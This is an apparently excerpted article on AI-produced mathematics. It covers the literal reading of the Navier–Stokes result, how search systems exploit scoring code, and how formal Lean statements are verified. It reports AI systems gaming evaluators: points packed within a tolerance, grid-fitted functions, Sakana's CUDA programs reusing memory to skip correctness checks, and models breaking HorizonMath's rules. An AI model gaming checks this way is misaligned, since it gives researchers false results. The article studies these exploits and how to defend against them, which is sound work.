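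The main theorem in OpenAI's *Finite Time Blowup for Navier–Stokes* holds for every positive viscosity. The fluid starts at rest, and a smooth force acts on it within a bounded region and for a limited time. At time 1, the speed becomes infinite while the energy stays bounded. The flow is a vortex that shrinks towards a point. At time τ before the blowup, its radius is proportional to τ^½ and its top speed grows slightly faster than τ^−½. The core's energy, roughly its volume times speed squared, goes to 0 because the volume shrinks quickly enough to offset the growing speed.

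C is difficult because the force must be smooth. One can calculate the force that would produce any given flow, so it is easy to write down a flow that blows up and define the force as whatever is left over in the equation. Normally that force blows up too. In OpenAI's construction, the vortex alone would need an unbounded force in a ring around its core. The proof adds rapid oscillations there, whose effects cancel the unbounded part and leave a force that stays smooth through time 1. If Fefferman had not required a smooth force, C would have been as trivial as the first version of Erdős 728.

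The theorem OpenAI proved in Lean is the formal statement that *Formal Conjectures* already contained, with changes only to imports, labels, namespace and notation. So the people who translated C and D were not the ones who needed a proof of them. Somebody still has to compare the Lean text with Fefferman's English, which Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* describes as the crucial part left to humans.

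Fefferman's English statement itself contained a mistake that affects D. The periodic version required the flow to repeat but not the pressure. Tao (2011), in *Localisation and Compactness Properties of the Navier-Stokes Global Regularity Problem*, called this a "technical loophole". A pressure that climbs steadily in one direction can accelerate the whole fluid, and Tao showed that this freedom makes it possible to remove the force from the problem altogether. D as first worded was therefore equivalent to the negation of B, and proving it would have required finding a periodic fluid that breaks down with no force on it. An erratum to the official statement now requires periodic pressure. OpenAI's forced blow-up proves the corrected form of D. Under the old wording, it would have proved C and left D open.

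### Whether the literal answer counts

Three days after the announcement, the Clay Mathematics Institute welcomed the news that the problem "has apparently been settled" and described its prize process as "deliberately unhurried" in its *Navier-Stokes Announcement* (2026). The institute's rules require a solution to appear in an approved academic outlet and then withstand at least two years of scrutiny, according to TVP World's *OpenAI claims AI solved a Millennium Prize math problem*. OpenAI does not intend to claim the prize.

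Fefferman told Quanta Magazine that he was "thrilled that the problem was solved". He gave most of the credit to Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, who had spent years developing blow-ups driven by an external force, though their forces were not smooth enough for the Clay problem.

Other specialists have reason to be less satisfied. Scientific American's *AI may have just solved a million-dollar math problem* reports that most of them write the problem without any force because they assume it makes no difference. The new method depends on the force, and it isn't clear that anyone can extend the proof to work without it. The proof therefore solves the problem as written but not the version many experts had in mind, and some may say that OpenAI used a loophole.

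One argument for the literal reading is fairness. A solver can work only from the published text, and if judges could reject a correct answer because they had privately meant something else, no solution would be safe. The argument is especially strong here because the wording can hardly be an oversight. Fefferman set the force to zero in A and B and allowed it in C and D, within a few lines of each other. He also required the force to be smooth, which kept C out of reach for 26 years.

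On the other hand, mathematicians pose a problem because they want to understand something, and the text is only their best attempt to say what. Many wanted to know whether a flow can develop a singularity, or blow up, without an outside force. Statements A and B address that question, and both remain open. There is some reason to expect progress, since OpenAI's agents also proved blow-up without any force for the Euler equations, which describe a fluid with no viscosity. But that result does not carry over, because viscosity smooths a flow.

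An answer can match a problem's wording without solving the problem. The n = 1 answer to Erdős 728 fits the original wording as exactly as OpenAI's theorem fits C, yet nobody would call it a solution. A better test is whether the problem's author would have let the question stand after seeing the answer. Fefferman evidently lets his stand, while Green changed his to ask for complex values. Erdős would surely have added the missing bound to 728, but Bloom could only guess what Erdős would have done with 124.

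A proof checker can't determine whether a formal statement matches what the problem's author intended, and sometimes people can't either. A report can still be accurate if it names the version that the proof settles. For example, Aristotle proved the 1997 version of Erdős 124, not the 1996 one, and OpenAI proved that a smooth force can make a viscous fluid blow up. Those descriptions are true whatever Erdős or the Clay Institute intended, but whether "solved Erdős 124" and "solved Navier–Stokes" are true depends on what they intended.

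## How search exploits errors in scoring code

An evaluator, like a formal statement, can fail to match the intended problem. Even a small error can matter because a search selects candidates by their scores, so it is more likely to keep a candidate whose score the error raises. Scientists and engineers can often tolerate small errors in the approximate software they use every day because they choose their inputs for reasons unrelated to those errors.

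### A simple model of selection

Suppose that one candidate in 100,000 is an exploit, and that every exploit outscores every genuine solution. The chance that N independent candidates include at least one exploit is 1 − (1 − 1/100,000)^N:

| Candidates tried | Chance of at least one exploit |
|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1% |
| 10,000 | 9.5% |
| 100,000 | 63% |
| 1,000,000 | 99.995% |

Suppose an evaluator is right about 99.999% of candidates but gives the rest higher scores than any genuine solution. Someone who tries it on a hundred candidates will almost certainly see nothing wrong, and even checking its verdicts by hand on 1,000 random candidates would leave a 99% chance of finding no error. A search over a million candidates will produce about ten of these exploits. Because the search returns the candidate with the highest score, it will return an exploit, however many genuine solutions it also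 found.

Real searches can be much larger. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025) describes tests of AlphaEvolve on 67 mathematical problems. When the goal was to find a single good object, AlphaEvolve usually evolved programs that search for it. Each program could try millions of candidates within a fixed time, such as 100 seconds. A thousand programs that each try a million candidates make a billion attempts, enough to turn up an exploit that occurs once in 100 million.

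The model assumes that candidates are independent, which is wrong for an evolutionary search. High-scoring programs become examples for the next round, so a weak exploit can lead to a stronger one. However, a language model mostly writes programs to solve the problem in its instructions, which may make exploits rarer than among random candidates.

The assumption that exploits outscore everything else matters more. FunSearch's cap set program left almost no room for exploits, because every proposal produced a valid set. If an evaluator's scores are never too low and at most 0.001 too high, the winner is at most 0.001 worse than the best candidate the search tried. Even that can be too large an error when the hoped-for improvement is very small. On one of the 67 problems, AlphaEvolve lowered an upper bound from 0.380927 to 0.380924, and an error in the sixth decimal place could have produced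 the same apparent progress.

### Points that almost coincide

*The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (Quanta Magazine, 2026) reports that AlphaEvolve improved on the best known solution to 23 of the 67 problems, matched it on 36, and fell short on eight. The researchers also encountered what they call a "cheating phenomenon". Tao (2025), in *math discovery at scale*, describes AlphaEvolve as "extremely good" at finding exploits in their code.

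Erdős asked whether every convex polygon has a vertex with no four other vertices at the same distance from it. A counterexample would be a convex polygon in which every vertex has four others at equal distance from it. The first evaluator used in AlphaEvolve's search for one accepted distances as equal if they agreed to high precision, and AlphaEvolve exploited this by putting many of the points in almost the same place.

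To see why this works, suppose the evaluator treats two distances as equal if they differ by less than 10⁻¹⁰. Draw a circle of radius 1, mark three places on it 120 degrees apart, and at each place put four points on the circle, spaced 10⁻¹² apart. The 12 points form a convex polygon because they all lie on one circle. From the first point of one cluster, the distances to the four points of the next are:

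- 1.7320508075689
- 1.7320508075694
- 1.7320508075699
- 1.7320508075704

The largest and smallest of the four distances differ by 1.5 × 10⁻¹², far less than the tolerance, so the evaluator counts all four as equal. The same happens at every vertex, so the polygon passes as a counterexample. But no vertex has even three others at exactly the same distance, because a circle centered on it crosses the original circle at most twice. A stricter tolerance doesn't help much, since the points can move closer together until the computer can no longer distinguish them.

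A search that makes small improvements can reach this exploit step by step, because each time the points in a cluster move closer together, their distances from the other clusters agree more closely.

In the version of the evaluator that Georgiev and colleagues published, the polygon is scaled to diameter 1 and the error in the distances is divided by the square of the shortest side. Halving the spacing within a cluster halves the error but divides the square by four, so the result gets twice as bad. Dividing by the side itself would have left it about the same. (The published formula for the error is a ratio that equals 1 for a perfect match, so presumably the code subtracts 1. Otherwise the evaluator would mostly reward long sides.)

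After this repair, AlphaEvolve found polygons in which every vertex has three others at equal distance from it, which people had already found, but none with four. The repair can also make a counterexample with a short side harder to find. Such a polygon would still have zero error, but the search has to reach it through imperfect polygons, and the penalty steers the search away from those with a short side.

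Nearly parallel lines cause a similar difficulty. Another problem is to arrange seven infinitely long cylinders of radius 1 so that each touches all the others. Two cylinders touch when their axes are exactly 2 apart. The usual formula for the distance between two lines divides by a quantity that approaches 0 as the lines become parallel, so it magnifies rounding errors. To prevent AlphaEvolve from exploiting these errors, the evaluator required the cylinders to touch within a cube of side 100. This requirement would also exclude a correct arrangement in which two cylinders touched outside the cube.

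### Functions that fit the grid

A computer often tests a condition on a whole interval by checking it at evenly spaced points. Consider f(x) = cos(2πnx), where n is a positive whole number. At every grid point x = k/n, f(x) = cos(2πk) = 1, so an evaluator that estimates the integral of f from 0 to 1 by averaging these values gets 1. The true integral is 0 because the positive and negative parts of each wave cancel.

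The same function defeats a test of whether f is ever negative. It passes at every grid point, although it is negative on half the interval and reaches −1 midway between neighbouring points. With n = 1,000, the evaluator calculates all thousand values correctly but wrongly concludes that f is never negative. Doubling the number of grid points would expose this function, but cos(4,000πx) would still pass.

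AlphaEvolve exploited its scoring code on the first problem the researchers tried. The problem is to find, roughly, how well a function can overlap with shifted copies of itself. The overlap is measured by the smallest integral of f(x)f(x + t) over x for any shift t from 0 to 1. If the integral of |f| is 1, the largest possible value of this measure is between 0.37 and 0.411. AlphaEvolve could propose any function, and it always ended up with a highly irregular one that received an impossibly high score because of errors in the numerical integration.

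A proven limit such as 0.411 helps detect exploits, since any score above it must be wrong. But many problems have no proven limit close to the best known solution, and an exploit that scored 0.40 on this problem would not have exceeded the limit.

Georgiev and colleagues write that they would now allow only bounded step functions with steps of a fixed width. The integrals then become finite sums, and the overlap changes linearly as the shift t moves from one multiple of the step width to the next. If the range of shifts is a whole number of steps, the smallest and largest overlaps occur at those multiples, so checking only these points gives their exact values.

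This rules out smooth functions, but a step function can approximate a smooth one closely if it has enough steps. On a related problem, AlphaEvolve used a step function with 50,000 steps to raise a lower bound from the previous best of 0.9016 to 0.961.

### The moving sofa

The moving sofa problem is to find the flat shape of largest area that can pass around a right-angled corner in a corridor of width 1. AlphaEvolve proposed a path as a list of positions and rotations. The evaluator started with a shape that filled the corridor and removed every part that would leave the corridor along that path. The score was the area of what remained.

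An evaluator that checks the sofa only at the positions listed in a path can miss collisions between them. Suppose a path lists only a start and a finish. A straight sofa 1 unit wide and 10 units long fits in the first arm of the corridor at the start and in the second arm at the finish, so it scores 10, even though it would have to pass through a wall to get there. The largest sofa that can turn the corner has an area of about 2.22.

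Tao describes the remedy as a conservative scoring function, which counts only the parts of the sofa that provably stay inside the corridor at all times. One way to do this is to limit how far the sofa moves from one listed position to the next. If no point moves more than 0.001, a point that is at least 0.001 from every wall at each listed position cannot cross a wall in between.

The conservative evaluator discards a thin strip along the edge of the sofa, even where the sofa would have fitted. The best sofas touch the walls, so it always undervalues them slightly. The loss was small in this case. AlphaEvolve came within 0.02% of the optimal sofa, whose shape was already known. For a three-dimensional version with two bends, it found a shape with a volume of at least 1.81 by the conservative calculation and about 1.84 by estimate. Even the lower figure exceeds 1.77, the estimate for the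 better of two earlier candidates.

### Exact and interval arithmetic

Most software stores decimals in floating-point form, which keeps about 16 significant digits. If a program adds 1 to 10¹⁶ and then subtracts 10¹⁶, it gets 0, because rounding drops the 1. A search can find inputs where such rounding errors raise the score. Exact arithmetic avoids this by storing each number as a ratio of two whole numbers.

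Evaluators that use fractions can be slower. On a problem about functions and their Fourier transforms, Georgiev and colleagues wrote a fast floating-point evaluator, which they call "leaky", and a slower, more reliable one that uses fractions. Fractions also cannot describe every object. For example, no equilateral triangle in the plane has only fractions as coordinates. If one did, its area and the square of its side would both be fractions, but the area is √3/4 times the square of the side, and √3 is irrational. An evaluator that requires fractional coordinates and exactly equal sides therefore rejects every equilateral triangle.

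The researchers accepted a restriction of this kind in a problem about how often points can lie on lines. Because floating-point arithmetic cannot determine whether a point is exactly on a line, they allowed only points with whole-number coordinates and lines whose slope and intercept are fractions, knowing that this excluded some arrangements.

Interval arithmetic is an alternative that can handle irrational numbers. It replaces each number with a range that certainly contains it. If a length is between 1.41 and 1.42, for example, its square is between 1.9881 and 2.0164. The input can also be a range, so the evaluator can check all the points between two grid points at once. For cos(2,000πx) with x anywhere from 0 to 0.001, the result is the range from −1 to 1, so the evaluator cannot certify that the function is never negative.

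Interval arithmetic often gives ranges that are too wide. The function x² − x + 0.3 is never less than 0.05, but for x between 0 and 1, interval arithmetic combines the smallest x² with the largest x and gives a lower limit of 0 − 1 + 0.3 = −0.7. An evaluator that requires a positive function would reject this one. Cutting the interval into 25 equal pieces solves the problem, because the lower limit on every piece is then at least 0.01. This takes only 25 calculations for one variable, but with ten variables, 25 pieces in each direction make about 10¹⁴ boxes.

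Interval arithmetic also usually cannot prove that two numbers are equal. It can show that two distances differ or agree to within a small amount, but Erdős's polygon question requires proof that they are exactly equal.

| Repair | What it prevents | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Exact arithmetic | Gains from rounding or tolerances | Slower; excludes objects that need irrational numbers |
| Interval arithmetic | Gains from rounding or from gaps between sample points | Slower; rejects true claims when ranges are too wide; rarely proves equality |
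| Conservative bounds | Scores that exceed the true value | Undervalues genuine solutions |
| Restricted candidates | Degenerate or irregular objects | May exclude the best solution |

One compromise is to search with a fast evaluator that accepts some invalid solutions, then check the best candidates with a strict one. This works well when the fast evaluator's errors are small. In the search for kissing arrangements, AlphaEvolve reduced the total overlap between spheres to below about 10⁻²⁰, small enough for the researchers to prove that an exact solution existed nearby. But if the search finds ten exploits that outscore every genuine solution and keeps only its ten best candidates, the strict evaluator will reject all ten, and the search will already have discarded the genuine solutions. Avoiding this requires running the strict evaluator during the search as well.

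People accept exploitable evaluators because a strict pass-or-fail score gives a search little guidance. The researchers scored the cylinders by the distances between them rather than by how many touch. This made the search faster and more successful because the score improved as AlphaEvolve's attempts got closer to a solution. A graded score like this necessarily rewards near misses, including those that can never become solutions, such as the polygon exploit.

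### Three kinds of evaluator

How much room an exploit has depends on what the evaluator measures.

| Kind | Example | What a high score establishes | Typical exploit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact certificate | Checking every condition on a finite table of digits | The object has the property that the code tests | Using a condition that the code leaves out |
| Numerical approximation | Comparing a formula with the first 20 digits of a constant | The property holds within a tolerance or at sampled points | Fitting the tolerance or the sample |
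| Performance proxy | Timing a program on test inputs | The program does well in those tests | Avoiding the work that the test is meant to measure |

*Measuring AI Progress Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification* (Wang, Motwani and colleagues, 2026) presents HorizonMath, a benchmark of 113 mostly unsolved problems, including some of the first two kinds. One problem is to find three Latin squares of order 10, which are 10 × 10 tables in which each digit from 0 to 9 appears once in every row and column. When any two of the squares are overlaid, each of the 100 ordered pairs of digits must appear exactly once. Nobody knows whether three such squares exist, but a short program can check every condition without rounding.

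People can read too much into even a sound certificate. AlphaEvolve searched for sets of N numbers whose sums and products take few different values. The best known constructions give about N^1.5 values as N grows, and AlphaEvolve found sets that did slightly better than N^1.5. The counts were right, but the researchers concluded that the advantage came from the modest size of the examples and would not last as N grew. *Evolving Local Corrections for Global Constructions in Combinatorics* (2026), which also uses AlphaEvolve, likewise leaves mathematicians to derive general theorems from finite examples.

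HorizonMath's numerical problems ask for a closed form, an exact formula for a constant that people can so far only calculate as a decimal. The evaluator accepts a formula if it matches the constant to 20 digits, or to fewer if fewer are reliably known. Chance matches are unlikely at 20 digits. If the values of random formulas are spread evenly between 0 and 1, about one in 100,000 will match a given constant to five decimal places, so a million formulas will produce about ten false matches. At 20 decimal places, the expected number of false matches from a million formulas is 10⁻¹⁴.

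But formulas are not random, and some near misses are much closer than chance would suggest. The number e^(π√163) is 262,537,412,640,768,743.99999999999925..., which is less than a trillionth away from a whole number. A comparison rounded to 20 significant digits would accept that whole number as an exact formula. Wang and colleagues therefore call the accepted formulas strong conjectures until someone proves them.

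More often, an answer matches because it contains the calculation it was supposed to replace. A model can write out the constant's decimal value or return a program that computes the integral numerically. The rules forbid both. The prompt gives at most five significant digits of the constant, but a model can calculate more from the definition. GPT-5.6 Sol, running in OpenAI's coding tool Codex, gave 50 answers that matched numerically but broke the rules, and GPT-5.4 Pro gave 43. Without a second check, most of the apparent discoveries would have been answers like these.

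The second check is a language model that reads each answer and looks for forbidden operations. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that it may miss subtle loopholes or reject unusual but valid answers. Adamczewski and Bloom point out that the soundness of such a benchmark depends on this kind of filter and on hand-crafted code. Using language models as evaluators calls for caution, since AlphaEvolve also learned to exploit an evaluator that relied on a cheap one. Experts also checked the answers for the six new results that HorizonMath reports.

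Proxy measures of performance leave the most room for exploitation, because skipping work is often the easiest way to improve the quantity people care about. In February 2025, Sakana AI announced the AI CUDA Engineer, a system that combines language models with evolutionary search to write fast programs for graphics processors. *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (2025) reports the company's claim that these programs ran 10 to 100 times as fast as ordinary PyTorch code. PyTorch is a standard machine-learning library. Outside users could not reproduce the gains. One measured a threefold slowdown, according to Kowatek's *Sakana walks back claims that its AI can dramatically speed up model training*.

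Import AI (2025) recounts that a user who examined the programs found that the system had exploited a memory error in the evaluation code. Sakana then confirmed that in a number of cases this had "allowed it to avoid checking for correctness". Such an exploit can be very simple. Suppose an evaluator calculates the right answer, runs the candidate program and compares the two results. If the candidate returns memory that still contains the right answer, it passes and runs extremely fast because it hasn't calculated anything.

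The AI CUDA Engineer's evaluator had a correctness test and a timer. The timer may have worked perfectly, but a fast time is useful only if the program gives correct results. When the correctness test let incorrect programs through, programs could score better by doing less of the work. Weak tests of this sort are common in benchmarks for AI agents. *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops* (Zhong, Segal and colleagues, 2026) found that leading models, given only the task description, could exploit the evaluators of 323 out of 1,968 tasks (16%).

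A proxy can also be misleading when the code has no bug. AlphaEvolve worked on a problem from the 2025 IMO about covering an n × n grid with as few rectangular tiles as possible, leaving exactly one square uncovered in each row and column. The instructions asked for a method that worked for every n, but the evaluator tested only perfect squares, such as 36 and 2,025. AlphaEvolve found a method that was optimal for perfect squares but gave inconsistent results for other values of n. Fixing this would have required testing other values of n, not more arithmetic precision.

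### Correct solutions that an evaluator rejects

All the repairs make an evaluator stricter, so they increase the risk of rejecting a correct solution. Search makes this error harder to notice than an exploit, because an exploit rises to the top of the ranking, where somebody may look at it, while a correct solution with a low score is lost among millions of failures. Rejecting half of the correct solutions does little harm if there are many, but some problems may have only one.

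FrontierMath: Open Problems, Epoch AI's collection of unsolved problems, has had this trouble. Each problem comes with a custom program that checks proposed solutions. Some of these evaluators do little more than substitute whole numbers into an equation, while others depend on specialized mathematical software. According to Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath*, some accept strong numerical evidence instead of a proof. For instance, a program that quickly factors a few very large numbers would almost certainly contain a new idea, but its success would not prove that the method always works.

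On 31 July 2026, Epoch AI withdrew two problems because of their evaluators. One was to find a surface with many singularities (points where it is not smooth), and the other was to find an algorithm that decides whether a knot can be untied by passing the string through itself once. According to the changelog in Epoch AI's *Open Problems*, the evaluators "would not detect correct solutions with high enough fidelity". That wording suggests false rejections at least as much as exploits. A month earlier, Epoch AI had noted that the evaluator for the surface problem could not yet handle one of the methods in the problem's instructions.

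In September, Epoch AI withdrew another problem, which asked for a counterexample to a conjecture in algebra, because its staff were no longer confident that any counterexample would be small enough for the evaluator to check.

Some correct answers cannot be submitted to an evaluator. An evaluator that checks three Latin squares can confirm that such squares exist, but it cannot accept a proof that none do. Epoch AI guesses that at least 10%, and probably less than 40%, of its open problems have no solution that their evaluators could accept. A proof that one of the objects was impossible would settle the question, but Epoch AI would have to rely on other mathematicians to confirm it.

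A low score can be correct even when researchers expected a higher one. Georgiev and colleagues used AlphaEvolve to map which pairs of constants make a certain inequality about polynomials true. They thought they knew the answer and expected the search to rule out every other pair, but it failed to rule out some. They then noticed that they had overlooked the problem's requirement that the polynomial's roots add up to zero. With that condition, the inequality appeared to hold for more pairs than they had thought, and another mathematician later proved that it does.

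The most practical test for false rejections is to run the evaluator on known solutions. Epoch AI tests its evaluators on solved variants of the open problems. The moving sofa problem provided a similar test, since a conservative evaluator that gave the known optimal sofa a poor score would have been too strict. The test is weaker for an unsolved problem, because the first correct solution may take a form that nobody allowed for when writing the code.

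## How formal statements are checked

Reviewers can't test a formal statement by running it on known solutions, as they can with an evaluator. They can read it, test its definitions, try to prove or disprove it, compare it with a second translation, or ask a language model to judge it, but all of these methods miss errors.

### Reading by experts

Someone who knows both Lean and the relevant mathematics must review every contribution to *Formal Conjectures*. Both kinds of knowledge are needed because a Lean expert will probably spot a misused division, while a number theorist is more likely to notice that a question about primes only makes sense for large N. Six experts, including core Mathlib maintainers, also audited the general setup and the initial problems before the first release in May 2025.

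Reading a formal statement can be quick, as in an example from July 2026 that Kevin Buzzard describes in *Human mathematicians are being outcounterexampled*. In a finite group with n elements, combining any element with itself n times gives the identity. About 60 years earlier, Alexander Grothendieck had asked whether the same holds for certain group schemes, which are groups defined by equations. OpenAI's model Sol found a group scheme of order 4 for which it fails, and another model, Fable, wrote 1,076 lines of Lean to prove the result. Buzzard took less than five minutes to confirm that the statement used only concepts from Mathlib, that it asserted the existence of a counterexample, and that the file compiled.

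The length of a proof hardly matters to someone checking a formal statement, but they also have to check every definition the statement uses from outside Mathlib. At five minutes each, one person could read all 1,642 open conjectures in *Formal Conjectures* in about 137 hours. In practice it would take much longer, because many of the conjectures rely on the collection's own definitions and nobody is an expert in all the subjects.

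A reader also has to notice what a theorem assumes. In May 2026, the company Logical Intelligence formalized a machine-found counterexample to a conjecture of Erdős. Its theorem assumed a deep result in number theory, because nobody had yet proved that result in Lean. A month later, Boris Alexeev used Sol to produce a version without the assumption, in 1.2 million lines of code.

For some results, the only check a person makes at first is reading the statement. In October 2026, OpenAI released hundreds of results at once, some with Lean proofs. One was a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central problem about how hard it is to find approximate solutions. Aaronson (2026) wrote the next day, in *The Mathocalypse*, that humans had apparently understood almost none of the proofs.

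Yet a month later, nobody had systematically checked what the Lean files in the release stated, according to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on Buzzard's blog. Mastodon user theHigherGeometer (2026) quotes the post's estimate that around 38 of 290 files do not state the main theorem of the paper they accompany. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is the paper's Corollary 5.4. OpenAI never claimed otherwise, but a reader who sees Lean code next to a paper will easily assume that it covers the headline result.

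### Testing the definitions

A test lemma is a small theorem that should be easy to prove if a definition is right. The definition of polynomials with odd coefficients, which went wrong because Mathlib gives every polynomial infinitely many coefficients, could have had this one:

```
theorem test_odd_coeffs :
    (1 + 3 * X + 5 * X ^ 2 : ℤ[X]).HasOddCoeffs := by
  sorry
```

Under the faulty definition, the coefficient of x³ is 0, so nobody can replace the `sorry` with a proof. Contributors can often prove finite tests with the single word `decide`, which makes Lean compute the answer.

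*Formal Conjectures* contains 2,144 test statements and 608 API statements, which together make up 36.4% of the collection. The API statements establish general properties of a definition for use elsewhere.

The tests are unevenly spread. The table below counts supporting statements, which include a few textbook results as well as tests and API statements:

| Source of the problems | Research statements | Supporting statements | Supporting per research statement |
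|---|---|---|---|
| Encyclopedia of integer sequences | 345 | 1,455 | 4.2 |
| Erdős problems | 2,770 | 654 | 0.24 |

Sequences are presumably easier to test, since a contributor can compare the first few terms with the published list. The 36.4% is therefore weak evidence of how well contributors have tested the Erdős problems, where AI systems have made many of their claims.

Contributors can catch a definition that is too narrow by testing it on familiar examples that should satisfy it. To catch one that is too broad, they also need examples that should fail. For instance, the faulty definition of covering a group would have failed a test that the even integers and the multiples of 3 do not together cover the integers.

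Tests do not catch misunderstandings that their author shares. For example, the collection has a proof that the even numbers have density ½. This is a sensible test, but the natural, upper and lower densities of the even numbers are all ½, so it could not have shown which of them Erdős meant in problem 741. Tests of a definition also do not detect mistakes in theorems that use it, such as a misplaced quantifier.

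### Trying to prove and disprove the statement

Google DeepMind runs AlphaProof on new submissions to *Formal Conjectures* before the maintainers accept them, and AI provers regularly try to prove and disprove statements already in the collection. If a prover quickly settles a famous open problem, people look for a mistake in the statement. The maintainers report that inspecting these results by hand mostly reveals misformalizations.

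A prover can also try to derive a contradiction from a theorem's hypotheses alone. If it succeeds, the theorem is vacuous. Feng and colleagues note that developers already filter training data for AI provers this way. Another warning sign is a proof that doesn't use a hypothesis that ought to matter. For example, the reversed version of the extreme value theorem can be proved without using compactness or continuity, which should make a reader suspicious even though the theorem is true.

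This method works best on statements whose errors make them easy. If a statement is wrong but as hard as the intended problem, the prover fails, as it would on a faithful one. For easy textbook theorems, a quick proof isn't evidence of an error, because one would expect a faithful statement to have a quick proof too.

The warning has also become less reliable as provers have improved. All 68 conjectures in FrontierMath Erdős were open in August 2026, and by the end of October, people and AI systems had solved 17 of them. In the earlier example of 1,000 conjectures, 30 of which were weakened, suppose the prover improves from proving 1% of the faithful ones to proving 25%. Reviewers would then have to find the same 15 spurious proofs among about 240 genuine ones instead of 10.

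### Translating a second time

One way to check a Lean statement against the original English problem is to translate it back into English. A model that has not seen the problem writes the translation, and a person or another model compares it with the original. This can expose a missing hypothesis or a reversed quantifier, and a person can make the comparison without knowing Lean.

The back-translation has to start from the bare code, without names or comments that reveal the intended statement. *Formal Conjectures* contains a theorem called `hartshorne_conjecture`, with an English version in the comment above it. A model given either of these could write out the correct conjecture even if the Lean code expressed something else. Even without such hints, back-translation tends to hide errors that depend on types. If a and b are natural numbers, most people would translate `a - b` as "a minus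 b", which matches the original English statement but hides the fact that Lean truncates the subtraction at zero.

Another approach is to have two translators work separately and use a prover to show that their formal statements are equivalent. Google DeepMind did this with machine and expert translations when it trained AlphaProof's translator. It works well against slips such as a misplaced bracket, since two translators are unlikely to make the same slip.

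Two translators can easily share a misunderstanding. They may start from the same ambiguous sentence, use the same faulty library definition or, if they are language models, have learned the same habits. In the FormalMath problem about b² − 4b + 5, two translators who both declared b to be a natural number would have produced equivalent but false statements.

Suppose the wording of 10 problems in 100 misleads every translator in the same way, and each translator makes unrelated mistakes on 10% of the other 90. A single translator gets 19 problems wrong. Two translators agree on about 83, and 10 of those agreements (12%) are wrong. Requiring a third translator to agree raises the error rate slightly, to 13%, because the same 10 are wrong out of only about 76 agreements.

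An equivalence check can also accept wrong translations, because any two false statements are equivalent. An "if and only if" holds whenever both sides have the same truth value, so two translations with unrelated errors will pass if a prover can refute each of them. It makes sense to try disproving both before comparing them.

Mohammad and Sheikh avoid a second full translation by testing a statement's consequences. A language model reads the English and writes probes, which are claims that should or should not follow from the theorem. Software translates the probes into Lean and tries to prove or disprove that the formal statement implies each one. In the earlier example, where a theorem about groups became a false theorem about monoids, a good probe would be the claim that the map from (a, b) to a + b on pairs of natural numbers sends different pairs to different numbers. The monoid version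 implies this claim, and the group version should not.

Mohammad and Sheikh tested the method on 2,183 pairs of English and Lean statements from six areas of mathematics. It detected 89.6% of the unfaithful statements and wrongly flagged 3.0% of the faithful ones. A language model acting as judge detected 63.3%, and checking whether Lean accepted the statement as well formed detected 41.2%. The 41.2% is surprising because Mohammad and Sheikh define the target errors as ones that Lean accepts. The test favours their method somewhat, since the probes target the same four kinds of error that are labelled in the benchmark.

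They also derive a lower bound on the chance of detecting an error, but it is too weak to be useful in practice. With k probes, the bound is 1 − δ − kη, where δ is the chance that no probe exposes the error and η is the chance that the prover runs out of time on a probe it could have settled. They estimate η at about 0.07, so with 32 probes kη is about 2.24 and the bound is negative. The measured rate of 89.6% is much better evidence.

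The probes come from the same English sentence as the statement under test, and a language model interprets both. If the model misreads a convention the same way each time, every probe will be consistent with the mistake.

### AI judges

Asking a language model whether a formal statement matches its source takes less effort than any of the methods above. Feng and colleagues ran the most detailed test of this approach and found, as mentioned earlier, that even the best model rarely finds every defect. Their benchmark has 460 pairs of English and Lean statements, with the surrounding textbook passages and Lean definitions. The model has to link each phrase of the English to the Lean that expresses it, point out anything without a counterpart, and label each link faithful or unfaithful. A statement counts as unfaithful if any of its links is unfaithful.

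GPT-6 Astra's overall verdicts were right 93.1% of the time, an average of its accuracy on faithful statements and its accuracy on unfaithful ones. So it usually detected that a statement was flawed, even if its list of defects was incomplete. When a statement had two defects, it found exactly one in 68% of cases. Feng and colleagues calculate that this figure would be 48% if it found each defect independently. Perhaps a model that has found one reason to reject a statement searches less thoroughly for another. A reviewer who uses such a judge should therefore run it again after each correction.

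A judge of this quality could still be very useful. In the example with 30 weakened conjectures in 1,000, suppose it correctly classifies 93% of the weakened statements and 93% of the faithful ones. About two weakened statements would remain after filtering. A prover that succeeds on half of the weakened statements and 1% of the faithful ones would then produce one spurious proof for every nine genuine ones, instead of three for every two. This assumes that the weakened statements the judge misses are no easier to prove than the others, and that the judge is given all the relevant context, which the researchers had collected by hand.

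The judge did much worse without context. The researchers tested it on 85 statements whose faithfulness depended on information outside the sentence, such as whether a vector space is real or complex, and withheld that information. GPT-6 Astra judged only 28.2% of the statements impossible to decide, and called 46.3% unfaithful and 25.5% faithful. When the researchers supplied the missing information, it judged both possible readings correctly 96.9% of the time. The model could evidently handle the mathematics but failed to detect that it was choosing a convention, a mistake people also make when translating Erdős's problems.

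The human labels are not a perfect standard either. Four experts spent about eight person-months on the annotations, and a second annotator reviewed every item. The final version kept 81.9% of the original links. The second annotator was revising existing work, so two people working separately would probably have agreed less. Some of the changes may concern only where a phrase begins or ends, so the experts did not necessarily disagree about the faithfulness of 18% of the statements.

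These methods would probably have performed as follows on some of the errors described earlier:

| Error | Test lemmas | Attempted disproof | Equivalence with a second translation | Expert reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficients above a polynomial's degree | Catch it | Depends on the theorem | Catches it unless both translators forget | May miss it |
| Erdős 944: one set of vertices for every k | Miss it | Catches it | Catches it | May miss it, as the cause is elsewhere in the file |
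| Green 58: N = 1 allowed | Miss it | Catches it | Misses it if both follow the wording | A number theorist should catch it |
| Erdős 741: which density | Miss it | Misses it | Misses it if both choose the same reading | A specialist may catch it |
| Green 57: real or complex functions | Miss it | Misses it | Misses it if both choose real functions | Only Green could be sure |

Software is good at catching the first three errors. The last two depend on the intended meaning, so the only real check is to ask someone who knows it.

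### Statements fixed before the proof

Even careful readers may judge a formal statement too leniently when it comes with an impressive proof. The person writing the statement has even more reason to be lenient, because the proof may support only a slightly weaker version. Publishing the statement before anyone has a proof reduces both problems.

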